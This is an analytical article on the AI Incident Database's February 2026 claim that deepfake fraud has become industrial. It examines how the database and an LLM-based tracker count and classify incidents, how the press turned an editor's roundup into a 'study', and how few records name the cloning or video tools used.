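# Cheap voice-cloning and video tools in the AI Incident Database's finding on industrial-scale deepfake fraud

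## What the February 2026 report said and who said it

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of harms and near harms from artificial intelligence, built mostly from news reports. Its editors group all reports of one event, or one connected scheme, under a numbered incident ID, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had passed 1,800. About every three months, the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, reviews the new records in a blog post called a roundup. He headed the first part of his 2 February 2026 roundup "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". The Guardian took up the argument four days later, and other outlets soon presented it as a study of cheap and accessible tools.

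### The terms

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Fraudsters use several kinds, and some are much harder to make than others.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that software makes from a recording of a particular person to imitate their voice. It may be a short plea for money over the phone or the whole soundtrack of an advertisement.

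A lip-sync video starts from real footage or a photograph. The maker adds a new soundtrack, often a voice clone, and uses software to redraw the mouth to match it. The AI Incident Database holds a November 2026 warning from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia about an advertisement of roughly this sort. Someone had changed the sound and other elements of a real video of the surgeon Erik Brecelj so that he seemed to endorse a parasite remedy.

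A live face swap replaces the face on a camera feed during a call, so the victim can ask the impostor questions and get answers. It is slower work because every call needs an operator, while a fraudster can show one lip-sync advertisement to thousands of people.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned, can be downloaded and run by anyone without the maker's supervision. A company that offers voice cloning through a website can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't do either when someone runs a copy of the model on their own computer. The IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, highlighted in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

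### Atherton's roundup

Atherton (2026), a post in *AI Incident Roundup*, covers the 108 incident IDs (1254 to 1361) that the database added from November 2025 through January 2026. Besides fraud, the incidents involve synthetic sexual imagery, failures by courts and government bodies, chatbots that gave wrong or dangerous answers, and physical systems such as robotaxis. Atherton describes impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive thread in this batch, as in earlier ones.

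The scheme Atherton describes hardly varies. Someone fabricates an endorsement by a well-known person, usually a politician, media personality, celebrity or business leader, and distributes it over a large social network. A viewer who responds enters what he calls a funnel, a term borrowed from marketing, and goes through a series of steps that ends in a money transfer. His examples come from Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece, Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus. They also include many impersonations of Elon Musk and a medical variant in which fake doctors sell wellness products.

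On this account, the fake has to withstand scrutiny only until the viewer acts. Atherton calls the deepfake the front end of an "industrial fraud stack", and the systems behind it make the fraud industrial in his sense. Advertising systems on the big platforms already find receptive people and measure what they click on, so a fraudster can produce many versions at low cost, adjust them to the response, and direct whoever answers to a payment route that is already in place.

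Atherton calls the pattern "industrialized plausibility", which he says describes the main threat better than "superintelligence". He breaks it down as "cheap realism + distribution + weak verification". Only the first of those terms concerns cloning and video tools. "Industrial" here describes how the fraud is organised, and Atherton gives no overall estimate of how many people it reaches or how much money it steals.

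He does not say how many of the records involve fraud either. The passage cites 19 of the 108 incident IDs. Other incidents on the list plainly belong with them, such as one in which a play-school owner in Indore, India, reportedly lost ₹97,500 to a caller with a cloned voice, but the reader has to identify them from the titles.

Atherton asserts in the roundup that deepfakes are cheap to produce, but he quotes no price and names no voice or video product, probably because his sources seldom do. He told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article in TIME, that when a scam runs on Facebook or Instagram, the press names Meta but does not report "what tools were used to create the scam". A catalogue made from such stories can show that fraudsters reportedly used deepfakes, but it offers little evidence of what those deepfakes cost.

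Atherton probably knows these records better than anyone, since the AI Incident Database credits him with contributing 902 incidents, against 93 for the next named person. But his method is interpretive. He has a doctorate in English and a stated interest in how genre and narrative frame events, and he drew explicitly on literary and cultural criticism to interpret the incidents in the preceding *AI Incident Roundup* (2025). That post contained an earlier form of the February argument, that if anything was surprising, it was how "ordinary" deepfake-enabled fraud had become. The phrase "default business model" is best read the same way, as an experienced editor's description of a pattern he keeps seeing.

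### The Guardian's article

Aisha Down reported on the roundup in the Guardian on 6 February 2026 and interviewed three people who had not written it. Much of what readers associate with the database's "finding" comes from those interviews.

The two strongest phrases came from Simon Mylius, who told Down that fake content could now be produced "by pretty much anybody" and that there was "effectively no barrier to entry". Neither phrase is in the roundup. Mylius is an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, according to Booth, and leads the AI Incident Tracker, a separate project that uses a language model to sort the AIID's records into risk categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the tool as a proof of concept, and the tracker's current home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still presents its trends as indicative. Mylius also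 told Down that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation had been the largest category of reported incidents in 11 of the previous 12 months, a figure based on the tracker. His remark about barriers seems to be an informed opinion rather than a finding from the tracker, which classifies risks and harms and does not test what a beginner can do with a cloning tool.

Fred Heiding, who researches AI and cybersecurity at Harvard, similarly said that the tools have become so cheap that almost anyone can use them. Unlike the other statements, his distinguished between voice and video. He considered voice cloning already excellent but thought deepfake video still had room to improve.

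If Heiding was right that video is weaker than voice cloning, Atherton's roundup is a little surprising, because most of its examples are endorsement videos. Atherton's point about plausibility could explain this, since a video that would fail a careful inspection may still convince someone scrolling through a feed on a phone. The explanation works less well for a long video call, where the victim has time to look. In the third interview, Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, described a situation of that kind, a job interview with an apparently faked candidate.

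The article also misnames the premier of Western Australia, whose likeness appeared in a YouTube investment scam. He is Roger Cook, and Atherton lists him correctly under incident 1261. The error does not affect the argument.

In the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April, Atherton (2026) wrote that he had offered an "analysis" and that Down's article had taken it up. *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), published by the Irish technology site on 9 February, gives it a higher status, attributing the news to "a study by the AI Incident Database". The article then immediately describes the tools as surprisingly cheap, which implies that the database had assessed their prices. It next states that British consumers lost £9.4 billion to "AI fraud" in the first nine months of 2025, but it gives no source for that sum, and no similar figure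 appears in the roundup. It ends with Heiding's remarks, correctly credited to him and to the Guardian.

The meaning of the number 108 also changed. *The era of 'seeing is believing' is over*, an opinion piece by Tallant, who heads a company that sells remote contracting software, opens with deepfake fraud on "an industrial scale" and then cites the 108 new entries as evidence, calling them probably the tip of the iceberg. The entries include a Waymo car that reportedly ran over a cat in San Francisco and a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through, though a reader would naturally take all 108 for deepfake frauds. As Atherton had pointed out, they did not all happen in those three months; one dates from 2020.

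The word "study" came from the coverage. A study would usually say which frauds it set out to sample, how it decided that AI was involved, and what share of all fraud the cases represent. Atherton did not attempt or claim to do any of this.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

After a few newsrooms had covered the story, it contained at least three claims: that fakes are cheap to make, that anyone can run the scam, and that such fraud is now common. These claims are easy to confuse because each makes the others more believable, but any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

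Prices and tests of actual products can show whether fakes are cheap, but there is good reason to think they have become technically easier to make. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) attributes much of the change to diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step. These have largely replaced an older family of generators whose flickers and glitches used to give fakes away. As a result, consumer hardware can now animate a face from a single example and clone a voice in real time. This does not show what results a first-time user would get on that hardware, or after how many attempts.

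Running a deepfake scam takes much more than making the fake. Mylius's first phrase was about producing content, but his second, "effectively no barrier to entry", is vaguer and more easily read as covering the fraud too. Someone with a convincing video of a finance minister still has to get it in front of savers and get their money. A case in the AI Incident Database shows how much labour this can take. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology and took at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. The group had separate teams for "lead generation", "new customers", "public relations" and "returning customers". It looks much more like a company than a lone amateur, though one case proves little about the others.

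A list of reported cases is a weak guide to how common the fraud is unless one knows what share of cases gets reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released the day after Atherton's post, found that reported incidents of AI-enabled crime were rising but that systematic data on their frequency and severity were limited. Scams remained the largest group in Atherton's next roundup, with 22 of 109 new incident IDs. By August, in the *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July, he was warning readers not to treat such groupings as measures of how often harms occur, because they partly reflect what he had chosen to research.

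Atherton's description of an industry is also in some tension with Mylius's "no barrier to entry". An industry suggests established operators who divide the labour, have repeat customers and invest in infrastructure, while "no barrier to entry" suggests a crowd of newcomers. Both could be true if somebody sells the infrastructure to beginners as a service, or if fakes have become trivial to make while the rest of the operation is still difficult. The coverage does not show which of these possibilities is right, and they call for different remedies. Checks by a voice-cloning company do little to stop a gang that runs its own software, but they may do a lot to stop an opportunist.

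### What the barrier consists of

In economics, a "barrier to entry" is anything that keeps newcomers out of a market. A would-be deepfake fraudster faces five: the need for money, skill, source recordings, the tool maker's permission, and a way to reach victims and collect payment. Mylius's phrase is literally true only if all five have become negligible.

A fraudster pays for a subscription to a cloning service or a computer to run a model, as well as any advertisements, phone lines and staff, so cheaper software may make little difference to the total cost. The fraud can also require several skills, including getting a program to produce a passable voice and writing a script that persuades a stranger to part with savings. Keeping up a false identity through a live conversation is harder than either.

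Source recordings are the speech, footage or photographs that the software uses to copy a person. They are abundant for heads of government and Elon Musk, which may partly explain why such people appear so often in Atherton's list, though their fame is enough to explain it. A caller who wants to imitate a private person's daughter first has to find a recording of her voice.

The tool maker's permission is the easiest part to control deliberately. A commercial service can require proof of consent, block the names of politicians, or ban a customer. The effect of these measures depends on how strict the service is and on whether people can download an open-weight model of similar quality.

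Cloning tools help least with reaching victims and collecting payment. Atherton's formula includes the first step as "distribution" but leaves out the second. In the Swedish case on his list, 5,000 people reportedly lost 500 million kronor to deepfake investment advertisements. That fraud required someone to place the advertisements on a platform and someone to have accounts ready to receive the money.

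## How the database counts incidents and what the count can show

The AI Incident Database counts the Swedish investment fraud, which has thousands of reported victims, as one incident, and it counts the single phone call to a play-school owner in Indore the same way. Knowing how cases enter the database and who classifies them helps in judging whether the number of incidents supports a claim about industrial-scale fraud.

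### From news story to incident ID

Most entries start with a news story about some harm, which a reader can submit through a public form or an editor can find. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists this form and a separate view for reviewing submissions. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the database, reviews every submitted report. If a second newspaper covers the same scam, editors add its story to the existing incident ID.

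The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, an average of between four and five reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The database merges reports of the same event into one incident, so a famous case isn't counted many times. But it still misses any fraud that no journalist covered, or whose coverage nobody submitted.

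The editors work from what reporters, police and victims have said, which is presumably why nearly every deepfake in the February list is "purported", "alleged" or "reported". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm and the technical details is unavoidable. In a fraud case, even the use of a deepfake can be uncertain. For example, a mother who sent money after hearing what sounded like her daughter's voice on the phone may have no recording to test.

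*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) argues that people who submit and review incidents by hand bring their own biases and classify similar harms differently. It recommends regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification.

Even in a perfectly edited list, some entries would cover far more people than others. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. A few of the 2025 entries were composites that covered many people, so while the number of entries rose sixfold, the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

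The fraud records vary just as much in scale. Incident 1509 is about a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer champion Martin Lewis, while incident 1486 is about a scam network that reportedly used 15,500 web domains.

### How the tracker sorts the incidents

The AI Incident Tracker calls a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, twice for each finished record. In the first call, the model summarises the raw news reports and identifies the harms they describe. It also assigns the incident to a broad risk domain and a narrower subdomain, and labels the cause, for instance by whether someone acted intentionally.

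The second call rates the severity of each harm on ten scales, including financial loss. Mylius kept this step separate to make the ratings more objective. The model now receives only structured information about the harms, because he found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassifications. The tool saves a short justification for every decision, so a person can trace why it classified a case as fraud rather than, for example, disinformation.

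Mylius also did some spot checks. In roughly 20% of incidents, the severity rating was one or two points away from that of a human who had read the reports. In a few incidents the gap was much wider, which he could sometimes trace to thin or inconsistent reporting. He advised readers to treat the trends as "illustrative" until further validation.

That 20% spot-check figure covers severity but not the subdomain labels, which are the basis for the claim that fraud is the largest category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that tested both. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then settled their differences to agree on a set of answers. The team compared those answers with the classifications of eight language models, including the version of Claude Sonnet that the tracker was using.

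The two reviewers often disagreed with each other about severity. Their agreement score was 0.31, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Statisticians conventionally call this level "fair". Some of the mismatch in Mylius's spot checks may therefore arise because severity is hard for anyone to judge.

On subdomains, the models matched the settled answers about as often as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. The models that did worse fell short by about one incident in ten. This is mildly reassuring, but only two of the ten incidents came from the domain that contains fraud, so the pilot shows very little about how a model separates scams from neighbouring categories. The team plans to run a larger study and to reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions, which could change all of the tracker's totals.

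### Fraud as the largest category in 11 of 12 months

Mylius told the Guardian that frauds, scams and targeted manipulation had led in 11 of the previous 12 months. He was naming a category in MIT's taxonomy of AI risks, subdomain 4.3, which is part of domain 4, malicious actors and misuse.

The AI Incident Database reproduces the definition of the subdomain, which covers "using AI systems to gain a personal advantage over others" through "cheating, fraud, scams, blackmail, or targeted manipulation of beliefs or behavior". One of its examples is "impersonating a trusted or fake individual for illegitimate financial benefit", which fits deepfake fraud well. The others are "AI-facilitated plagiarism for research or education" and "creating humiliating or sexual imagery".

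So the category is much wider than deepfake fraud and can include incidents that involve no deepfake. Several incidents on the February list could fit the definition but have nothing to do with fake endorsements or cloned voices. For example, students at three South Korean universities reportedly cheated in their midterms with AI, and pupils at several schools reportedly made nude images of classmates. The tracker allows only one subdomain per incident, and the model could instead put the images under subdomain 1.2, exposure to toxic content, whose definition mentions pornography.

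Atherton's own groupings give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Of the incidents added from February to April 2026, Atherton put 22 under scams and 11 under synthetic sexual abuse. If the classifier had placed both groups in 4.3, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", a third of those incidents would have been sexual imagery. The category's total is therefore not a reliable count of deepfake scams.

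The category is large. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* puts 329 of the 426 incidents in the malicious-actors domain in subdomain 4.3. The page is undated, but it lists that domain as 35% of the full dataset, which implies a total of about 1,217 incidents. The figures therefore probably date from around October 2025, when the database held 1,200. By this estimate, subdomain 4.3 made up about 27% of all incidents. An older snapshot on the AI Incident Database's site has 193 of 988 incidents in 4.3, or just under 20%.

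According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, the category's share has risen every year since 2022, and systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. That half includes political fakes and sexual images as well as scams.

The monthly figure is less impressive than it sounds because each month contains few cases. The technology news site TechRound reported that the publication Cybernews counted 346 incidents in 2025, with deepfakes of all kinds the largest group at 179. The tracker attributes 57% of the risks reported that year to malicious actors. If subdomain 4.3 made up the same share of the malicious-actor domain in 2025 as it did overall, it accounted for about 44% of the year's incidents, or roughly 13 a month. The remaining 16 or so a month would then be spread across more than 20 other subdomains.

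A category of that size would lead in almost every month, so the 11-of-12 figure adds little information beyond the yearly share, except that it makes it unlikely that one or two extraordinary months produced the result. Fraud could have led in all 11 months without making up most of the incidents in any of them, since the largest of many categories can be well short of half.

### The later roundups

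Atherton sorts the new incidents by hand, and his scam category is narrower than 4.3. He gave no scam total for the batch he reviewed in February 2026, though he did in the next two roundups. Judging by the titles he lists, 27 to 29 of the 108 incidents in the February batch were frauds, depending on whether one includes borderline records such as the one on Meta's advertising systems.

| Incidents added | New incident IDs | Scams and fraud | Share |
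|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 27 to 29, counted from titles | 25–27% |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 22 | 20% |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 27 | 18% |

These shares have fallen since the Guardian's article, but that doesn't show that AI-enabled fraud has become a smaller part of the problem. The reasons apply equally to claims of a boom.

The category changed from "synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud" in May to "AI-enabled scams, impersonation, and fraud infrastructure" by August. The new category included platforms that scam networks reportedly use to run their operations. The first row of the table is based on titles alone and is less reliable than the other two.

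The other problem is that the count depends partly on where Atherton searched. From February to April, he ran concentrated searches of news sources and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for incidents the database had missed. Nine of his 22 scam records from that batch come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. They include a 2023 fake promotion using the footballer Luka Modrić and a series of Bulgarian advertisements for medical and joint-pain products from 2024.

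In the following batch, a similar search inflated a different category, political influence operations. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to look closely at the local press and then work backwards through earlier coverage. Judging by the incident titles in Atherton, 14 of the 25 political influence operations in that batch concern Kosovo, compared with one of the 27 scams. One editor's decision about what to research therefore almost changed which category was largest, since scams lead by 27 to 25 with the Kosovo incidents and by 26 to 11 without them.

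These searches probably made the database better. Its sources lean heavily towards English, and a faked cardiologist selling a hypertension product in Kosovo would be easy to miss from outside the country. But improving coverage of one region also makes the count no longer comparable with the previous quarter's, which is why Atherton warned in August against reading such clusters as frequencies.

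Each roundup includes old events that the editors have only just added. Of the 27 scams added from May to July, at least 15 have event dates before May. Nine of them happened in 2025, so the 2025 total was still growing months after people had begun to quote it. Incident 1509, the Somerset case, is dated 1 January 2020, perhaps because the editors knew only the year.

Such delays affect the whole database. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database showed, as newly added, a local television station's October 2022 report about a Kansas police lieutenant. Abraham and colleagues found that autonomous vehicle events were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. Any chart of incidents will therefore undercount recent months unless it includes an estimate of the reports still to come.

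### Why a rising count can't measure rising risk

Abraham and colleagues, who include Mylius and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, set out three things that a raw count mixes together. One can write them as a product:

*reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get reported*

If the number of reported deepfake frauds doubles, fraudsters may be making twice as many attempts, or the same number of attempts may be succeeding twice as often. The frauds may also be unchanged, with journalists covering twice as many of them. Only a higher success rate would mean that an individual deepfake had become more dangerous, and the count alone can't distinguish it from the other two explanations.

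Media attention, the factor people mention most, can push the count either way. Booth reported Atherton's view that the rise in AI incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, accepts this but adds that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It judges that underreporting "heavily dominates", which would make the true growth steeper than the recorded growth. This is a suspicion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for deepfake scams, since news outlets are unlikely to report every new Elon Musk deepfake.

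The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a separate monitor that collects incidents from the news. In late November 2026 it listed about 19,349 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a hazard is a potential danger that may not have harmed anyone. Still, the large gap suggests that a total depends heavily on the rules for collecting it. The OECD also observed that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

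Journalists are also selective about which stories they cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, found a bias towards acute, legally visible and socially alarming events. It predicts that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, will be undercounted.

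A deepfake investment scam often makes a good news story, with a famous face, a named victim and a sum of money. This may help put fraud at the top of the rankings, because some other AI harms rarely produce a single reportable event. But plenty of frauds must be too small to interest a newspaper, or too embarrassing for the victim to mention. The database could easily overrepresent fraud relative to other AI harms and still badly undercount the number of frauds.

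The database's quarterly totals don't show a reliable trend either, because the searches in the Balkans and Kosovo changed its bias between one quarter and the next. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends hold up better than absolute numbers when the biases stay stable, because a constant bias affects both periods equally. If a database always captures 5% of frauds, for example, a doubling in its records means that the number of frauds has doubled.

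Another approach is to divide the number of incidents by a measure of how much the technology is used. This works fairly well for self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and publishes how many miles the cars have driven. No authority collects similar data for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the popularity of eight open-source software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They added up the "stars" that users had given the projects, halving each star's weight every two years, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

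The team's adjusted figures for deepfakes shifted to a new level and stayed there, while those for self-driving cars rose and fell. That fits the idea that deepfake incidents have become a permanent feature, but the denominator is weak because it counts stars. A star takes one click and may come from a student or a security researcher, while a fraudster who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service adds nothing to the count. The team presented its results as indicative and judged statistical models of this kind, including its own, inadequate for determining risk without expert judgement.

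Atherton's February post came to be called a "study", which the same paper treats as a sign that the public wants such statements and that there is a responsibility to get them right.

The records can provide a minimum estimate of harm because, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, true harm cannot be lower than the harm already on record. For deepfake fraud, this minimum holds only if the reports were right that AI was involved. With that condition, the database is good evidence that impersonation scams have reached victims in dozens of places and languages, and that the same few scripts keep recurring. A handful of mistaken entries could change a monthly ranking but would not change these broader findings.

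Atherton defends news reports on similar grounds. He told Booth that they remain one of the best public sources on AI's harms for now, but that everything reported worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of those affected. Mengesha and colleagues found that the official reporting rules in the EU and California cover only certain AI systems or developers and a narrow range of serious harms, and that neither requires the reports to be made public. Both also rely on companies to report incidents, which people running fake investment schemes are unlikely to do.

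## Which tools the incident records name

The records of the 18 deepfake scams Atherton cites in his February passage on fraud appear to name no voice or video product. (He also cites incident 1268, which is about Meta's advertising systems and involves no particular fake.) For ten of the 18, the AI Incident Database's developer field contains only generic phrases such as "deepfake technology developers". The titles of the other eight mention no such product. As of July 2026, none of the 18 was on the database's *ElevenLabs* page, which lists incidents linked to that voice-cloning company.

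| Incident | Person imitated | Medium | Event date | Reported loss | Tool named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1254 | Doliyana Bunnak, Thai news anchor; Anne Jakkraphong Jakrajutatip, Miss Universe chief executive | Facebook video | June 2025 | None given | Generic entry |
| 1255 | Patchari Raksawong, Thai news anchor; two business leaders | Facebook video | August 2025 | None given | Generic entry |
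| 1256 | Gabriel Mellqvist, Swedish journalist; Günter Mårder, investor | Videos and profiles on Meta platforms | 2025 | SEK 500 million | Generic entry |
| 1260 | Andrew Forrest, Australian billionaire | Facebook video | January 2024 | None given | Generic entry |
| 1261 | Roger Cook, premier of Western Australia | YouTube video | November 2025 | None given | Generic entry |
| 1271 | Kyriakos Pierrakakis, Greek finance minister | Facebook video | November 2025 | None given | Generic entry |
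| 1276 | Elon Musk | Online video | October 2023 | CA$177,023 | Generic entry |
| 1288 | Lindsay de Sausmarez, Guernsey's chief minister | Video, images, fake news articles | August 2025 | None given | None in title |
| 1289 | Robert Abela, prime minister of Malta | Video | July 2025 | Over €53,000 (one victim) | Generic entry |
| 1290 | Maltese ministers, journalists and financial experts | Videos and fake news pages | October 2025 | Losses, no figure | None in title |
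| 1293 | Nikos Christodoulides, president of Cyprus; two other politicians | Video | December 2025 | €10,000–15,000, possibly each (about 15 victims) | Generic entry |
| 1306 | Elon Musk | Not specified | December 2025 | $45,000 | None in title |
| 1314 | A doctor | Not specified | December 2025 | $200,000 | None in title |
| 1317 | Elon Musk | Not specified | December 2025 | None given | None in title |
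| 1325 | Elon Musk; the television show *Dragons' Den* | Facebook video | December 2025 | $2.3 million (two victims) | None in title |
| 1328 | Elon Musk | Not specified | January 2026 | $50,000 | None in title |
| 1341 | David Amron, US physician; several celebrities | Facebook video | December 2025 | About $300 | Generic entry |
| 1359 | Unnamed "influencers" | TikTok posts | March 2025 | None given | None in title |

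Half of the entries have no figure for the loss, often because the source was an official warning or a fact-check rather than a victim's story. GNA's *AI scam targets islanders with fake minister posts* (2025), for example, carries a police warning from Guernsey. The other figures vary widely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1341* is about a woman who spent roughly $300 on a cream that did nothing for her lipedema, a painful build-up of fat. MEXC (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report of two losses totaling $2.3 million in the Canadian case. The larger, $1.7 million, began with a transfer of $250, according to Money.ca's *Ontarian loses $1.7M in a cryptocurrency scam*.

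None of Atherton's examples describes a fraud that relied on a cloned voice alone, although four titles don't specify the medium. The February batch contains voice scams, including the phone call to the play-school owner in Indore and the "Phantom Hacker" scheme (1280), but he left both out of this passage. His examples therefore provide little information about voice cloning on its own. Voice probably still matters in many of them, since all ten generic entries list developers of synthetic audio or voice cloning alongside deepfake developers.

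Only two of the 18 events happened before 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1276* (2025), a retired couple in Ottawa came across the Elon Musk video in about October 2023. CTV News reported their loss in January 2024, and the editors created the record in November 2025, a few days after a second broadcast. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1260* (2025) describes an altered talk by Andrew Forrest that investigators found on Facebook in January 2024. The editors separated this case from a larger record on "Quantum AI" scams.

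These cases weaken the idea, also in the Guardian's article, that the capability arrived "suddenly". A fake good enough to start a six-figure fraud was online more than two years before the article. But two cases can't show how much skill such a fake took in 2023. The cluster of 16 later events doesn't show a surge either, because the editors work mostly from recent news.

### What the developer field contains

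Each AI Incident Database (AIID) record has a sentence identifying who developed the AI system, who deployed it, and who was harmed. The editors need an entry for the developer even when nobody knows who it was. An older version of *Incident 1261*, the Roger Cook case, lists "Unknown deepfake technology developers." Another version, which the AIID publishes in Japanese, omits the word "Unknown," which makes the label sound more like a known group of companies but adds no information.

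Some records do name software, but not the software used to make the deepfakes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1255* lists "Crystallum AI" among the implicated systems, but that is the fake investment the video advertised. Facebook and YouTube are where people saw the fakes. The Maltese record names Telegram and AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely, but its entries for the technology that produced the prime minister's face and voice are again generic.

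More coverage doesn't seem to solve the problem of unnamed tools. The generic entry *Voice cloning technology developers* includes some of the AI Incident Database's most heavily reported deepfake cases. One, with 30 reports, covers the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with a purported deepfake of its chief financial officer. Another, with 26, covers the fraudsters who allegedly cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and got nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti. The entry also includes cases from 2026, such as that of a California mother who wired $5,400 to Mexico after a five-hour call in which she believed she had heard her kidnapped daughter.

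Booth reported in TIME that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton attributed this to news stories that name the platform but not the tool. The share is probably much higher for deepfake scams, because Booth's figure covers all incidents, including many with chatbots and robotaxis, where the product is usually obvious. The share may also become harder to measure, since counts that search for the word "unknown" will miss the relabelled records.

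The record of the Roger Cook video doesn't show whether a fraudster made it with a consumer subscription, an open-weight model or the help of a paid specialist.

### What shows that AI was used

The records of the Swedish and Cypriot cases contain little technical evidence. The largest loss in the table came from "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters buy a thinly traded share, persuade others to buy it so that the price rises, and sell their own shares before it collapses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256*, the fraudsters promoted false stock tips on Meta's platforms with fabricated videos and profiles of Swedish finance figures, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder.

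The reported 500 million kronor (about US$52.5 million) averages about 100,000 kronor for each of the roughly 5,000 victims. The record is dated 24 October 2025, when the broadcaster TV4 ran the earliest report the editors had found, but the fraud reportedly went on throughout the year.

Sveriges Radio's *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025) says the fraudsters used deepfake advertisements. It names no tool and mentions no examination of the footage. Mellqvist can confirm that he never recommended the shares, but that doesn't show how the fake was made.

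Some of the 5,000 victims may never have seen a fake video, although the AIID's title attributes the whole 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. Sveriges Radio gives that sum as the total for pump-and-dump scams on social media and then describes deepfake advertisements as the fraudsters' method. TV4 and the news site Omni both refer to fake profiles created with AI, and a profile can consist of a photograph and some text.

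The Cypriot case is much smaller and rests on one article. in-cyprus' *AI-generated scam videos using Cyprus president and celebrities dupe victims* (2025) describes a video in which President Christodoulides appeared with the politicians Averof Neophytou and Haris Georgiades to promote an investment platform that promised prosperity for all. The article reports that around 15 people "lost between €10,000 and €15,000". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1293* presents this as the loss per person, which would total between €150,000 and €225,000. It could also be the group's total loss, in which case the average was €1,000 or less.

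The in-cyprus article includes no analysis of the video. Its main source, the digital security commissioner Giorgos Michailidis, said that even experts lacked tools to detect such fakes, and advised people to look closely at hands and fingers. The article places the case in a longer series. Earlier in 2025, fraudsters had used the businessman Stelios Haji-Ioannou to advertise returns of up to 96%, and had put the singer Anna Vissi and the European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde into similar videos. The Christodoulides video seems very likely to have been a deepfake too, but mainly because it fits this pattern and a president wouldn't promote such a platform.

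The two Thai cases have better evidence, because fact-checkers at the public broadcaster Thai PBS looked for the original footage. In the first, Thai PBS (2025) traced the pictures to its own news programme of 24 June 2025 and to an interview with the Miss Universe executive that a foreign outlet published in 2023. The head of an AI company also pointed out that the mouth area was blurry and its movements didn't match the sound. Bunnak, the anchor, said that there had been at least three or four similar incidents within a year and that this fake was the most realistic so far, which suggests that the fakes are improving.

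In the second case, Thai PBS found that the pictures came from a flood report that had been online since 2013. Someone had replaced the English narration with a synthetic Thai voice and added the logo of *Thai PBS World Tonight*. The anchor in the clip had never presented the news for Thai PBS, and the programme broadcasts only in English. The advertisement still collected over 1,200 likes.

Thai PBS also ran the clip through a detector from Hive, which gave a 72.3% probability that it was an AI deepfake. The original clip is stronger evidence because it is an older video with the same pictures but different words, so the advertisement must be an alteration. The detector score is only an estimate of whether the clip was synthetic, and it does not identify the program that produced it.

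Details can also change between an article and the database. The AIID's summary of the Roger Cook case says the video reportedly used less than ten seconds of real footage and voice. But in ABC News' *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), the state's consumer protection commissioner, Trish Blake, was talking about deepfakes in general when she said that fraudsters "need no more than 10 seconds". She said that in this video the lips were out of time with the words and the hands looked unusual. How much footage the video's makers used remains unknown.

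### The records that do name products

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 683*, from March 2024, is the clearest exception among the scam records. According to its summary, scammers used tools from HeyGen, a company that makes AI video software, and ElevenLabs to produce deepfakes of four women: Michel Janse, Olga Loiek, Shadé Zahrai and Carrie Williams. Unlike most of the February titles, the summary doesn't use "purportedly" or "allegedly".

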